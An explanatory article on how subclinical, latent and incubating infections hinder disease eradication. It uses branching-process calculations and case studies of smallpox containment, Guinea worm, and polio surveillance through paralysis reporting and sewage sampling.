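# Subclinical infection, latency and relapse as obstacles to finding every case

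## What it takes to find every case

People can carry an infection without feeling ill, and some of them can pass it on. Doctors rarely see these people because they have no reason to visit a clinic. A campaign to eradicate a disease has to account for them, since one undetected carrier may be enough to start it spreading again.

Eradication campaigns have a mixed history. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated worldwide, thirteen years after a global campaign began, according to the Open University's *The eradication of smallpox*. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* notes that campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws (a bacterial infection that mainly affects the skin) had failed.

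Two of those definitions are easy to mix up. Elimination of an infection means that deliberate efforts have brought new infections down to zero in a defined area, such as a country, which must still guard against the infection returning from outside. Eradication means that new infections have fallen to zero permanently and worldwide, so vaccination and other measures can stop. Dowdle separately defines elimination of a disease, in which cases of the illness fall to zero but the agent that causes it may remain. His example is tetanus in newborns, which is caused by a bacterium that lives in the soil. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published one group's proposal to replace "elimination" with "regional eradication". But "elimination" and "eradication" are still common, and the Carter Center, an American charity, defines them almost exactly as Dowdle does.

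### Three ways for an infection to be hidden

The textbook *Medical Microbiology* (1996), edited by Baron, defines infection as the replication of organisms in a host's tissues and disease as observable illness.

The incubation period is the time from infection until symptoms appear. The infectious period begins when the person can infect others, and *Toward Standardizing a Lexicon of Infectious Disease Modeling Terms* recommends the name "latent period" for the time between infection and that point. The name can confuse newcomers, because a latent infection is one that persists in the body without symptoms and can become active later.

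It matters a great deal whether people fall ill before or after they become infectious. People with SARS or MERS typically fall ill well before they become infectious, according to *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*, whereas people with covid or the 2009 pandemic influenza often infect others before they feel ill.

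An infected person without symptoms may be in one of three situations. In the first, called subclinical infection, the person never has recognisable symptoms, though the immune system may respond. Subclinical infections matter to a campaign mainly if they spread. Those caused by smallpox did not, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the WHO's history of smallpox eradication. Polio does spread from people with subclinical infections, and only about 1 in 200 type 1 poliovirus infections causes paralysis in people without immunity.

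The infection may also be dormant and able to return. The bacteria that cause tuberculosis and leprosy can stay latent for many decades. *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the malaria parasites, leaves dormant forms called hypnozoites in the liver, and yaws has latent stages during which the skin looks healthy. A relapse occurs when a dormant form becomes active again without new exposure.

The remaining possibility is that the infection has not caused symptoms yet. Measles is most likely to spread during incubation, so a child can infect a classroom before anyone sees a rash. But the advantage for a campaign is that incubation eventually ends and the person falls ill.

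Infections don't always fit into one category. About 5% of people with typhoid become carriers, who have no symptoms but stay infectious for a long time, so a visible infection becomes hidden. Nobody can tell subclinical, latent and incubating infections apart by looking on the day of a survey, because people with any of them look healthy. The infections differ in what happens over the following weeks or decades.

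### Ending transmission without finding everyone

A campaign can stop an infection without finding every case. The reason is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people infected by one case. In a fully susceptible population without control measures, this number is called R0. A person with smallpox typically infected two to five others, by the Open University's figures, and a person with measles typically infects 10 to 20.

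Suppose that 1,000 people have an infection, and that vaccination and isolation hold R at 0.9. Those 1,000 infect about 900 people, who infect about 810, and after 66 generations the expected number of cases is below one. At R = 0.5 this takes ten generations. Nobody has to find the last case, because the chains of transmission die out on their own. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, shows that a chain is certain to die out whenever R is 1 or less, provided that some cases infect nobody. Miller also simulates ten outbreaks with R at 0.9, in which three cases in ten infect three people each and the rest infect no one. Most end immediately, but some last several generations.

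Finding cases is one way to reduce R. If health workers isolate a share f of cases before those cases infect anyone, R falls from R0 to R0(1 − f). They can miss some cases and still bring R below 1, but the share they must isolate in time is high. It is more than 80% when R0 = 5 and more than 95% when R0 = 20.

Hidden infections limit how far isolating cases can lower R. Suppose R0 is 5 and half of all infections are subclinical but just as infectious as the others. Even if health workers isolate every ill person instantly, R falls only to 2.5, and the infection keeps spreading. The campaign then has to reach people it can't identify, for example by vaccinating or treating everybody.

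### What missed cases can do once control stops

Vaccination and isolation can hold R at 0.9 only while they continue. Much of the appeal of eradication is that they can end, and *Lessons and Benefits* stresses that health authorities had to be completely confident that smallpox was gone before they gave up vaccinating. After these measures stop, R climbs back towards R0, perhaps over years, as children grow up without immunity. A missed case whose chain of infection would have died out during the campaign can then start an epidemic.

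An outbreak can also die out by chance. The mathematics for calculating that probability began with surnames. *The Branching Process* (Xia, 2025) recounts how Galton asked in the nineteenth century how likely a family name was to die out, and how Watson supplied part of the answer. The same method works for epidemics, with infections in place of sons. A branching process assumes that each case infects a random number of others, independently of all other cases, in a population so large that the infection never runs out of people to infect.

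A common choice for that random number is the Poisson distribution, under which a case infects exactly i people with probability exp(−R) × R^i / i!. Let q be the probability that the chain from a single missed case eventually dies out. If the case infects i people, then i new chains start, and all of them have to die out, which happens with probability q^i. Adding this up over every possible i gives

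q = exp(R(q − 1)).

The value q = 1 always solves the equation. If R is above 1, the equation also has a smaller solution, and Miller shows why that one is right by counting generations. With R = 2, the missed case infects nobody with probability exp(−2), or 0.135. Putting 0.135 into the right-hand side gives 0.177, the probability that the chain ends within two generations. Putting in 0.177 gives 0.193, and further repetitions settle at the smaller solution, 0.203.

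So the chain of infection from a single missed case dies out about one time in five. The chains from five missed cases all die out with probability 0.203^5, or about 3 times in 10,000.

These numbers depend on the Poisson assumption, but many infections spread less evenly, with most people infecting nobody and a few infecting many. Xia also gives results for the geometric distribution, which is more uneven. The formula in *Quantifying the future risk of dengue under climate change in Japan* allows for even more uneven spread through a dispersion parameter k. When k is small, a few cases cause most of the infections. At R = 2 and k = 0.1, roughly three-quarters of cases infect no one. In every row below, each case infects an average of 2 people.

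| Number of people each case infects | Chance that one missed case comes to nothing | Chance that five all come to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.20 | 0.03% |
| Geometric | 0.50 | 3% |
| Very uneven (k = 0.1) | 0.89 | 56% |

That range is so wide that a campaign can't judge the danger of a handful of missed cases from R alone. But uneven spreading helps less as the number of missed cases grows. With fifty missed cases, the chance that none of them leads to a sustained outbreak is about 0.3% even in the bottom row.

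Chains that die out also tend to do so quickly. For the Poisson case with R = 2, Xia calculates that they last 1.5 generations on average, and that a chain with ten current cases has about a one in eight million chance of dying out by luck. If the disease is easy to see, somebody will probably notice those ten cases, and the campaign can try again to stop the chain. But an infection that rarely causes symptoms may have spread far past ten cases before anyone knows there is a chain.

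### The odds of missing nobody

A campaign could try to avoid all this by making sure that it has found every case. Suppose it finds each case with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all n cases is then 0.99^n, which is 90% for ten cases, about 37% for 100, and 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 90% chance of finding all 1,000, the campaign would have to miss no more than about one case in 10,000 on average.

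The 99% figure is generous. *Lessons and Benefits* cites a costing study that assumed official reports captured about 2% of India's smallpox cases in 1967.

The two calculations can be combined. Suppose the campaign isolates every case it finds before that case infects anyone, and control then stops, so R returns to 2 with Poisson spread. Each case has a 1% chance of being missed, and each missed case has an 80% chance of starting a lasting chain of transmission. The probability that no such chain starts is then about 45% with 100 cases and about 3 in 10,000 with 1,000.

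The weak assumption here is that cases are missed independently. Missed cases cluster, because the same war or impassable road hides a whole district, and *Lessons and Benefits* notes that some governments suppressed reports of smallpox that they knew about. For the same average detection rate, clustering gives a campaign a better chance of missing nobody. But when the campaign does miss cases, the result is worse, because they are more likely to be a group of people who are already infecting one another.

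In practice, campaigns deal with this problem by searching repeatedly. They keep R below 1 while they wait for the remaining chains of transmission either to end or to produce detectable cases. How well this works depends on the infection.

### Five questions to ask of a hidden infection

1. Does it transmit while hidden? If it doesn't, as with subclinical smallpox, the campaign can ignore it for as long as it stays hidden. A latent infection may be harmless to others today and still infect them after a relapse, so the answer has to cover the person's future as well as the present.

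2. Does it end in a visible sign? An incubating infection usually does. A subclinical one doesn't, and the campaign can then learn of it only through a test or through somebody further along the chain who does fall ill. With polio that may take hundreds of infections.

3. Is its duration bounded? Incubation periods run from a few hours for some food poisoning to a few decades for tuberculosis, according to *Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases*. If hidden infections last three weeks at most, a few quiet months are strong evidence, provided that someone would have reported a case. If they can last thirty years, a few quiet months are weak evidence.

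4. Is there a test for it? Dowdle counts practical diagnostic tools among the main conditions for eradication. They have to detect infection at levels that can lead to transmission, and they have to be simple enough for laboratories all over the world. A test that works only on people who are already ill adds little to looking at them. Hypnozoites are a hard case, since routine blood tests for malaria don't detect them.

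5. Can it be treated without a test? If a medicine is safe and cheap enough to give to a whole village, health workers don't need to know which villagers are infected. A single dose of penicillin cures yaws, which makes this at least conceivable. It gets much harder when the medicine is risky for some healthy people, or when everyone has to take it repeatedly: *Lessons and Benefits* judges that giving each person a drug daily or weekly for weeks or months would be prohibitive in most areas.

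## Smallpox and the visible rash

Smallpox also had a hidden phase, lasting about twelve days, after which almost every infected person without immunity developed a rash that their neighbours could recognise. People rarely spread the virus before the rash appeared or had smallpox without one. The usual account says neither ever happened, but there is evidence that both did.

### From infection to scars

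Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner (2008), in *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, measured the incubation period in 131 patients who were exposed to smallpox on only one day, so their date of infection was known. Fever began an average of 12.5 days after infection, and 99% of patients fell ill within 18.6 days. Infected people felt well and could travel until the fever began, so they could carry smallpox into a new country before they became ill.

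The fever often came with enough pain and exhaustion to put the patient to bed. Two or three days later, sores opened in the mouth and throat and released large amounts of virus into the saliva. A rash also spread over the skin. Patients were most infectious during the first week of the rash and mostly infected people they lived with. The spots started flat, then rose, filled with fluid and later pus, and dried into scabs that dropped off after about three weeks. The scabs were full of live virus but rarely infected anyone, probably because the hardened pus trapped it.

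According to Breman's *Smallpox* (2021), the smallpox rash differed from chickenpox in two ways. All the spots were at the same stage at any one time, and they were densest on the outer parts of the body, whereas chickenpox is densest towards the middle. Breman puts the death rate at 30% for variola major, the severe form, and below 5% for variola minor, the mild form.

Many survivors of variola major had pitted scars on their faces for life. Survivors were also immune, and the virus was gone from their bodies, so none relapsed. The chickenpox virus, by contrast, can return decades later as shingles and infect children who have never had it, which is how it survives in communities too small and remote to sustain a continuous chain of new cases.

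### How much transmission isolation can reach

Isolating people when they fall ill prevents only the infections they would have caused afterwards. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, use θ (theta) for the share of transmission that isolation can't reach, because it comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any. On average, then, each infected person causes R0θ infections that are out of reach and R0(1 − θ) that are within reach. If isolation prevents a share e of the infections within reach, the reproduction number becomes

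R = R0(1 − e(1 − θ)).

If R0 = 5 and e = 0.9, then with θ = 0.05, R is about 0.7 and the outbreak dies out. With θ = 0.5, R is 2.75 and the outbreak grows. Perfect isolation can stop the outbreak only when θ is below 1/R0, that is, when people infect fewer than one other person, on average, before they have symptoms.

Fraser and colleagues estimated both numbers for four infections. The last column below shows 1/θ, using the highest plausible θ for SARS and smallpox and the lowest for HIV.

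| Infection | R0 | θ | Perfect isolation is enough if R0 is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30 to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | over 80% | 1.25 |

The model describes a best case, in which people mix at random and isolation starts as soon as symptoms appear. Any delay in isolation raises θ, because isolation also cannot prevent infections that occur during the delay.

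Fraser and colleagues find SARS the easiest of the four to control. Whether isolation alone can control smallpox depends on the true values of R0 and θ within those ranges. With R0 = 4 and θ = 0, isolating 90% of patients reduces R to 0.4, but with R0 = 10 and θ = 0.2 it leaves R at 2.8. They conclude that this level of isolation would not guarantee control of smallpox, but that adding effective tracing and quarantine of contacts would.

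The smallpox figure counts the rash as the first symptom, and researchers disagree about how much transmission happened before it. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the WHO's history, states that only patients with a rash passed the infection on. In rural Pakistan, Mack and colleagues found no significant transmission during the fever that precedes the rash. But Nishiura and colleagues estimate that 2.7% of transmission happened before the fever and another 21.1% between the start of the fever and the rash. The total, about 24%, is above the top of Fraser's range. If each patient would otherwise infect six people, isolating every patient perfectly when the rash appears still leaves R at 1.4. Isolating them all when the fever starts would bring it to about 0.16, but a fever alone doesn't distinguish smallpox from many other illnesses.

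The 24% is an inference, because nobody saw the moment of infection. In *Infectiousness of smallpox relative to disease age*, Nishiura and Eichner (2006) studied 223 cases in which they knew who had infected whom. They estimated when each infection happened from the time between the two patients' first symptoms and the usual spread of incubation periods. If a family misremembered the start of a fever by a day or two, some infections would be counted in the wrong period.

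Some early spread is plausible, however, because the sores in the mouth could open about a day before the rash showed on the skin, and that day may matter a good deal. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* simulates an epidemic in which health workers trace and vaccinate the people around each patient. The epidemic grows larger if patients are as infectious on the day before the rash as during its first week than if they are only 20% as infectious on that day.

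So isolating patients when the rash appeared was probably close to the threshold and may have fallen short of it. Health workers also needed a way to deal with the people a patient had already infected, and they could vaccinate them.

### Searching for the rash

Surveillance-containment means finding cases, isolating them and vaccinating the people around them. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988) describes how the method changed from a fairly casual routine into a strict one, mostly after September 1973.

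From 1971, search workers carried a plastic-covered card showing the rash and asked people whether they had seen anyone who looked like that. Schoolchildren were good informants and often knew of possible cases 10 kilometres or more away. The method needed no laboratory, and in Ethiopia and Somalia illiterate workers who knew the area did better than educated people from the cities.

In India the campaign borrowed more than 120,000 health workers from other programmes and gave each of them one to three villages a day, so that they could cover a state in seven to ten days. The first search, in 1973, turned up more than 10,000 cases. Supervisors reported that their staff had visited 90% of the villages, but separate teams checked and found that the true figure was less than half.

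After that, assessors routinely revisited 5 to 20% of places and asked residents whether a searcher had come, and later also whether they knew the amount of the reward and where to report a case. If searchers had missed more than 15% of the villages in an area, they had to search all of it again. Workers also had to look for chickenpox and measles. This kept them alert where smallpox had gone and helped assessors judge the searches, because an area that reported hardly any rashes of any kind had probably been searched poorly.

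Rewards brought in cases that searchers missed. India offered 50 rupees at the start of 1974 and 1,000 by July 1975, when some workers earned 10 rupees a day or less. At first health workers kept quiet about the reward because they hoped to claim it themselves, so the campaign created two rewards, one for the person who reported the case and one for the worker who investigated it. The share of outbreaks reported by the public varied by country. In India in 1974–1975, house-to-house searches found 62% of outbreaks and the public reported 8%. In Somalia in 1977 the public reported 48%, partly because young nomads found it profitable to look for cases.

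### Containing an outbreak

The campaign learned to assign searching and containment to different teams, because workers who had to contain every outbreak they found had a reason to avoid finding outbreaks.

Before vaccinating anyone, the containment team drew a map of the village, painted a number on each door and listed all the residents, because people found it harder to hide once their names were on a list. Some vaccinators stayed overnight to reach those who worked away during the day. Other teams went from house to house within 8 to 10 kilometres of the village, looking for more cases and vaccinating.

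The patient usually stayed at home. This was safer than hospital, where staff often put smallpox patients in wards with other people and let visitors come and go. Programme staff called these places "smallpox transmission hospitals". At the patient's home, the team nailed shut every door but one. Four hired guards took turns at that door, brought food and water, and vaccinated every visitor. If a supervisor found the door unguarded, all four lost their pay.

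A vaccinator stayed in the village for 28 days after the last patient fell ill, a period later extended to 42 days. This covered the incubation period, so anyone already infected when the team arrived would fall ill while somebody was there to notice.

The campaign never met its target of detecting 75% of outbreaks within 14 days of the first case, and India managed 57% in 1974–1975. After two weeks the first patient had already infected nearly everyone they were going to infect, so isolating that patient achieved little, but the team could still stop the next set of patients from infecting anybody. Containment in India quickly got better at this. The share of outbreaks in which new cases were still appearing more than 20 days after containment began fell from 25 to 30% in 1974 to 5% in 1975. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* estimates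 that the rapid response to importations into Europe between 1958 and 1973 reduced transmission after the imported cases by about 75%.

The benefit of vaccination for people who were already infected is harder to estimate. In a 1903–1904 outbreak in Leicester, none of the 210 contacts vaccinated on the first day after exposure developed smallpox, compared with 10 of the 116 vaccinated on the fourth day or later. Nishiura and colleagues point out that there was no comparable group of unvaccinated contacts, so these figures suggest some protection but don't measure it.

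### Reading old outbreaks from scars

The scars let health workers find outbreaks that no one had reported. In Bangladesh, surveys of pockmarked faces showed that official reports had captured less than 5% of cases before the programme began, according to Breman.

A scar doesn't show when a person had smallpox, but the illness can't have come before the person's birth. A pockmarked two-year-old in 1977 must have caught smallpox in 1974 or later. National surveys in India in 1977 examined 271,897 children below school age and found none with smallpox scars. They found scars on 38 of 224,297 schoolchildren and 650 of about 1.45 million adults, all from illnesses before 1975. The absence of scars among the youngest children was strong evidence for the commissions certifying India free of smallpox, because a chain of severe smallpox that had escaped every search would have scarred some of them.

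Looking for facial scars did not work for variola minor, which rarely left lasting ones. In Ethiopia and Somalia, health workers had to search the same areas repeatedly instead.

### Smallpox that nobody saw

Some people had smallpox infections without symptoms. Blood tests on vaccinated people who had been in contact with patients showed fresh immune responses in some who never fell ill. Sarkar, a virologist in Calcutta, and his colleagues looked for the virus in the throats of people who lived with patients. They found it in about one in ten, and only about a tenth of those carriers later developed smallpox. Sarkar's group warned against assuming that the others were harmless.

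*Lessons and Benefits* replies that people with subclinical infections did not transmit smallpox. Investigators could trace the vast majority of cases to close contact with somebody who had a rash. A person can also carry some virus in the throat without shedding enough to infect anyone else.

The success of containment is only limited evidence against silent spread, because the teams also vaccinated the household contacts who might have been silent carriers. The absence of later cases is stronger evidence. If silent carriers could keep smallpox going among themselves, patients with a rash would have continued to turn up after the last visible outbreak. None did after October 1977, apart from a 1978 outbreak in Birmingham that investigators linked to a laboratory. This rules out sustained silent spread but not an occasional infection from a carrier, which epidemiologists from the campaign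 later accepted had probably happened.

Mild cases were a bigger practical problem. Vaccinated people who caught smallpox tended to have fewer spots and less virus. In Indian household data reanalysed by Nishiura and colleagues, vaccinated patients infected 2.0% of their unvaccinated contacts, compared with 6.2% for unvaccinated patients. But vaccinated patients were more likely to be up and about and less likely to be correctly diagnosed. Two such patients in Yugoslavia in 1972 infected 11 and 16 people.

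Patients with variola minor in Ethiopia and Somalia could often work and travel, and saw little reason to stay in an isolation hut. More agreed to stay once the campaign promised them new clothes on recovery. Variola minor also ranked low among the health problems of poor countries, so fewer officials were looking for it. Ethiopia reported 722 cases of smallpox in 1970 and 26,329 in 1971, after active surveillance began.

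Even an obvious rash was useful only if somebody recognised and reported it. Doctors confused smallpox with chickenpox and sometimes missed its rare bleeding form. Some families hid patients because they distrusted the hospitals or objected to vaccination on religious grounds, and local health staff hid cases because they feared a reprimand. The campaign therefore had to search for cases, but a search could succeed because patients had visible signs of disease, unlike people with subclinical infections.

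### The vaccine and other advantages

The rash was only one of several features that helped eradication. *Lessons and Benefits* also credits the absence of an animal reservoir and of long-term carriers, lasting immunity after one attack, and a vaccine that survived heat and protected people for years after a single application. It warns against using the campaign as a template for other diseases, because no other human infection combines these features.

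Vaccination could stop transmission that isolation missed, and isolating patients with a rash lowered the share of people whom vaccination had to protect. In the earlier estimate, each patient would infect six people, and 24% of transmission comes before the rash. If isolation prevents 90% of the rest, R is about 1.9. R then drops below 1 if just under half of the people whom patients meet are immune. Without isolation, vaccination would have to protect more than 83%.

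Such coverage did not always stop smallpox. In 1967 about 81% of people in Matlab, a crowded district of Bangladesh, had been vaccinated, but Matlab still reported 119 cases. The district had 112 unvaccinated people per square kilometre, about twice the density of Nigeria's whole population at the time.

Smallpox also spread slowly. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980* gives an interval of 10 to 14 days between generations of cases, so a team that arrived two weeks late was one generation behind. With influenza, which takes about three days per generation, the team would have been four or five generations behind.

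### Guinea worm

Guinea worm disease has a much longer hidden phase, yet it has come close to eradication without a vaccine or a drug that cures it. People catch it by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the worm's larvae. For about a year they have no symptoms and can't infect anyone. Then a female worm, often close to a metre long, breaks through the skin, usually on the leg or foot, and takes days or weeks to come out. Many patients put the limb in water to relieve the severe pain, and the worm then releases its larvae, which crustaceans eat.

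In Fraser's terms, θ is practically zero, despite a year of incubation. Health workers have no routine test for the hidden infection, but they don't need one, because a patient who is kept away from sources of drinking water from the moment the worm appears infects nobody. Villagers can also filter their water, and health workers can treat ponds to kill the crustaceans. The Carter Center, which leads the campaign, estimates that there were 3.5 million cases in 1986. Between 2021 and 2024 there were about 15 a year.

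Searchers still have to keep visiting places that look free of the disease because the incubation is so long. A village can go eleven months without a case while several residents carry worms, and one of those residents may have moved to another district by the time the worm emerges.

Unlike smallpox, Guinea worm also infects animals, which makes it harder to eradicate. Chad has found far more infected dogs than infected people in recent years. The worm is just as visible when it comes out of a dog, but dogs can't report an infection or be told to stay out of ponds, so the programme in Chad pays owners to report infected dogs and keep them tied up.

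## Polio infections that cause no paralysis

Search workers could find smallpox by showing villagers a picture of the rash, but this could not work for polio because most people infected with poliovirus look well. They can still pass the virus on. In Fraser's terms, θ (the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms or without them) is close to 1, so isolating patients does very little to stop polio.

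### An infection of the gut

People mostly catch poliovirus by swallowing water or something else contaminated with an infected person's stool. The virus enters cells by attaching to CD155, a protein on their surface, and multiplies in the throat and gut. The newly infected person sheds it in their stool, usually for a few weeks.

In a small minority of people the virus also reaches the spinal cord and destroys motor neurons, the nerve cells that make muscles contract. The muscles go limp, often permanently. *Eradication and Current Status of Poliomyelitis in Pakistan* puts the death rate among paralysed patients at 5 to 10%. They die when the paralysis affects the muscles used for breathing or swallowing.

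Paralysis does not help poliovirus spread. The virus spreads from the gut and does its visible damage in the spinal cord, so a child can be highly infectious without ever being ill. Smallpox patients, by contrast, were most infectious when they were easiest to recognise.

Many researchers thought of polio purely as a disease of the nerves until Sabin and others disproved that view in the 1950s, according to *Humanized Mice for Live-Attenuated Vaccine Research*. *History and Future of Poliovaccination* (2005) describes polio as primarily an inapparent infection of the gut, and attributes the first epidemics, in the late nineteenth century, to better sanitation. The usual explanation is that babies had previously caught the virus in their first months, while their mothers' antibodies still protected them. In cleaner surroundings they caught it later, without that protection. If this is right,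 the virus was most widespread when hardly anybody knew of the disease.

HealthKnowledge's *Poliomyelitis* says that up to 95% of infections cause no symptoms, about 10% cause a minor illness such as vomiting or a cold, and fewer than 1% cause flaccid paralysis. A doctor has no reason to suspect polio in a child with a cold, so infections that cause only a minor illness also count as subclinical.

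### How many infections before somebody is paralysed

The paralysis-to-infection ratio is the share of infections in fully susceptible people that cause paralysis. *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, 2015) gives approximate ratios of 1 in 200 for type 1 (the only wild type still circulating), 1 in 2,000 for type 2, and 1 in 1,000 for type 3.

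The estimates date from the years before vaccination. Researchers could count the paralysed patients in a place and estimate how many people had caught the virus by testing blood for the antibodies that infection leaves behind. If 20,000 children in a city gained antibodies to type 1 over one summer and 100 of them became paralysed, the ratio of paralytic cases to infections would be 1 in 200.

Perepliotchikov, Ziv-Baran and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Numbers of Wild Poliovirus Excretors Using Quantitative Environmental Surveillance*, quote more exact figures of 1 in 180, 1 in 1,886 and 1 in 1,149. These figures are misleadingly precise, since HealthKnowledge lists estimates, not separated by type, ranging from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000.

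The ratio can be turned into the number of infections that must happen before a paralytic case is likely. *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?* treats each infection as an independent trial that causes paralysis with probability p. The probability that n infections in a row cause no paralysis is then (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one paralytic case, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

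n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p this is very nearly 3/p. With p = 1/200, n is 598.

| Poliovirus | Share of infections that paralyse | Infections for a 50% chance of a case | Infections for a 95% chance of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 in 200 | 140 | 600 |
| Type 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 1,400 | 6,000 |
| Type 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 |

An outbreak of 100 type 1 infections therefore has about a 61% chance of paralysing nobody. If each person infects two others, the total passes 600 only in the tenth generation. That generation alone contains more than 500 people, most of whom are about to infect others.

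The calculation also assumes that health workers find every paralysed child. If they find only half, the effective ratio for type 1 is 1 in 400, and it takes about 1,200 infections to have a 95% chance of finding a case. The most important assumption, that everyone who catches the virus is fully susceptible, is badly wrong in a vaccinated population.

### Infection in vaccinated people

Two kinds of vaccine protect against polio. The inactivated vaccine (IPV) is an injection of killed virus. It produces antibodies in the blood that stop the virus from reaching the nerves, but it protects the gut much less. The oral vaccine (OPV) comes as drops of live, weakened virus, which multiplies in the gut as the wild virus does. The immunity it leaves there limits later infection and shedding.

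A child who has had only IPV is well protected against paralysis but can still catch poliovirus, shed it and infect others. People who have had OPV or an earlier infection remain protected from paralysis but can catch the virus again as their gut immunity wanes. Kalkowska and colleagues include all these people in their model as able to catch and spread the virus.

Paralysis becomes a weaker signal of poliovirus spread as more of the infections occur in protected people. Suppose only one in ten type 1 infections is in somebody who could be paralysed. Then only 1 in 2,000 infections causes paralysis, and it takes 6,000 infections rather than 600 to have a 95% chance of at least one paralytic case. If only 3% of infections are in such people, it takes about 20,000. High IPV coverage protects children from paralysis, but it also means that doctors may see no sign of a large outbreak.

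OPV is better at stopping transmission, but it occasionally paralyses a vaccinated child or somebody close to them. Kalkowska and colleagues put the historical rate in the United States at about one case per 2.5 million doses, and the worldwide total at roughly 300 to 500 cases a year. The weakened virus can also spread from person to person. Where many people lack immunity, it can spread for long enough to regain the ability to paralyse, and it is then called a circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus.

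Type 2 has caused most of these vaccine-derived outbreaks. In April 2016 countries removed it from the routine oral vaccine, and health authorities kept a separate type 2 vaccine for outbreaks. Children born since then have mostly had IPV or nothing against type 2, so few have gut immunity to it. Type 2 also paralyzes the smallest share of the people it infects, which, together with the low immunity, makes it the type most able to spread unnoticed.

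The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, plans to stop using OPV altogether after it has eradicated the wild virus. This would end the creation of new vaccine-derived viruses. But IPV would then be the only vaccine in use, so if a virus had survived somewhere, more and more children could spread it without falling ill.

### People who shed the virus for years

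A typical infection ends within weeks, but a few people can't clear the virus because they have a disorder of the B cells, the immune cells that make antibodies. After a dose of OPV, they may shed vaccine-derived virus for months or years. Nathanson and Kew (2010), in *From Emergence to Eradication*, count these people among the challenges of ending polio permanently.

People who shed poliovirus for a long time are hard to find because they may feel no effects of the virus. Perepliotchikov and colleagues report that between 2005 and 2013 Israeli laboratories testing sewage occasionally found vaccine-derived viruses that had changed greatly from the vaccine, and that the people shedding them remained unidentified. Finding such a virus doesn't prove that anyone else has caught it, but somebody may still be shedding poliovirus long after person-to-person transmission has stopped, and could restart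 transmission if the people around them lack immunity.

### Looking for paralysis

Acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance is the main way of finding polio. Health workers report every child under 15 with sudden limp paralysis, whatever the suspected cause. They collect two stool samples at least 24 hours apart, within 14 days of the start of the paralysis, and keep them cold on the way to a laboratory, which tests them for poliovirus.

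Testing every child with limp paralysis also helps show whether a district is finding its cases. Other illnesses, such as Guillain–Barré syndrome, cause limp paralysis in at least about 1 in 100,000 children under 15 each year. A district with 500,000 children that age should therefore report five or more cases of limp paralysis a year even if it has no polio. If it reports none, its lack of reported polio cases is very weak evidence that polio is absent. Smallpox assessors used reports of chickenpox in the same way.

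The standards require more than one report per 100,000 children a year. Health workers must also investigate at least 80% of the cases within 48 hours of notification and obtain two adequate stool samples. A country can meet these standards on average and still have large gaps. Reporting tends to be worst in war zones and very poor areas, where polio is also most likely to persist. Kalkowska and colleagues warn that a good national average can conceal poor reporting in these areas. Laboratory confirmation can also be slow, and took 4 to 10 weeks in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia in 2003–2006.

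Even a perfect system for detecting paralysis would miss infections that don't cause it. To find some of these, health workers can test the stool of people around a paralysed child. In some places they take samples from at least five neighbourhood contacts if the child's own samples were inadequate. This sometimes works. *Afghanistan reports 6 wild poliovius cases in past week* (Herriman, 2026) describes a case in Kabul province that officials identified through a contact who tested positive. But health workers must first find a paralysed child, and the contacts may have stopped shedding the virus before anyone tests them.

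Blood tests are of limited use here because antibodies show that a person has been exposed to poliovirus or a vaccine, but not which virus it was or when.

### Sampling sewage

Laboratories can detect poliovirus in sewage whether or not the people shedding it are ill. Perepliotchikov and colleagues say that in countries with 90% vaccine coverage, monthly sewage sampling may be 1,000 to 10,000 times as sensitive as AFP surveillance. In Israel, automatic samplers collect a little sewage every half hour for a day. The laboratory then concentrates the combined sample and checks whether it contains virus that can infect cells in a dish.

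The same team tried to use the amount of viral RNA in the sewage to estimate how many people were shedding virus. To measure how much virus is lost on the way, they put known quantities of vaccine virus into Tel Aviv's sewers, partly by flushing it down public toilets, and measured what arrived downstream. Their method gives a result within a week. The estimate of how many people are infected is less certain than the finding that somebody is infected, because people shed different amounts and shed less as they recover.

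Sewage sampling can detect infections only among people whose waste reaches a sampled sewer or drain. Dawn (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, reported a warning that the virus could circulate undetected in areas without proper drainage. In parts of New York State, many homes use septic tanks instead of sewers. Where a sewer serves a very large population, the virus from a few people can be too dilute to detect. Choosing sites carefully helps, and India has had good results from sampling open sewers in crowded, high-risk areas.

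A positive sample also doesn't identify who is shedding the virus. It may come from a resident at the start of an outbreak or from a traveller who left the next day. In countries that use OPV, laboratories must distinguish dangerous viruses from the vaccine virus that recently vaccinated children shed. Repeated samples and genetic sequencing can resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Dating an infection from its mutations

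Poliovirus mutates as it spreads, so its genome gives a rough measure of how long it has been spreading. Laboratories usually compare the VP1 gene, which has about 900 positions. Roughly 1% of them, or about nine, change each year. If a newly found virus differs from an earlier one at 18 positions and descends directly from it, health workers probably missed about two years of its spread. In Borno, Nigeria, in 2016, such a comparison showed that wild virus had circulated undetected for years.

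The two viruses may instead descend from a common ancestor. The same 18 differences would then have built up across both branches in about one year. Dates based on few mutations are also imprecise. Mutations occur at random, so nine could have taken anywhere from about half a year to nearly two years.

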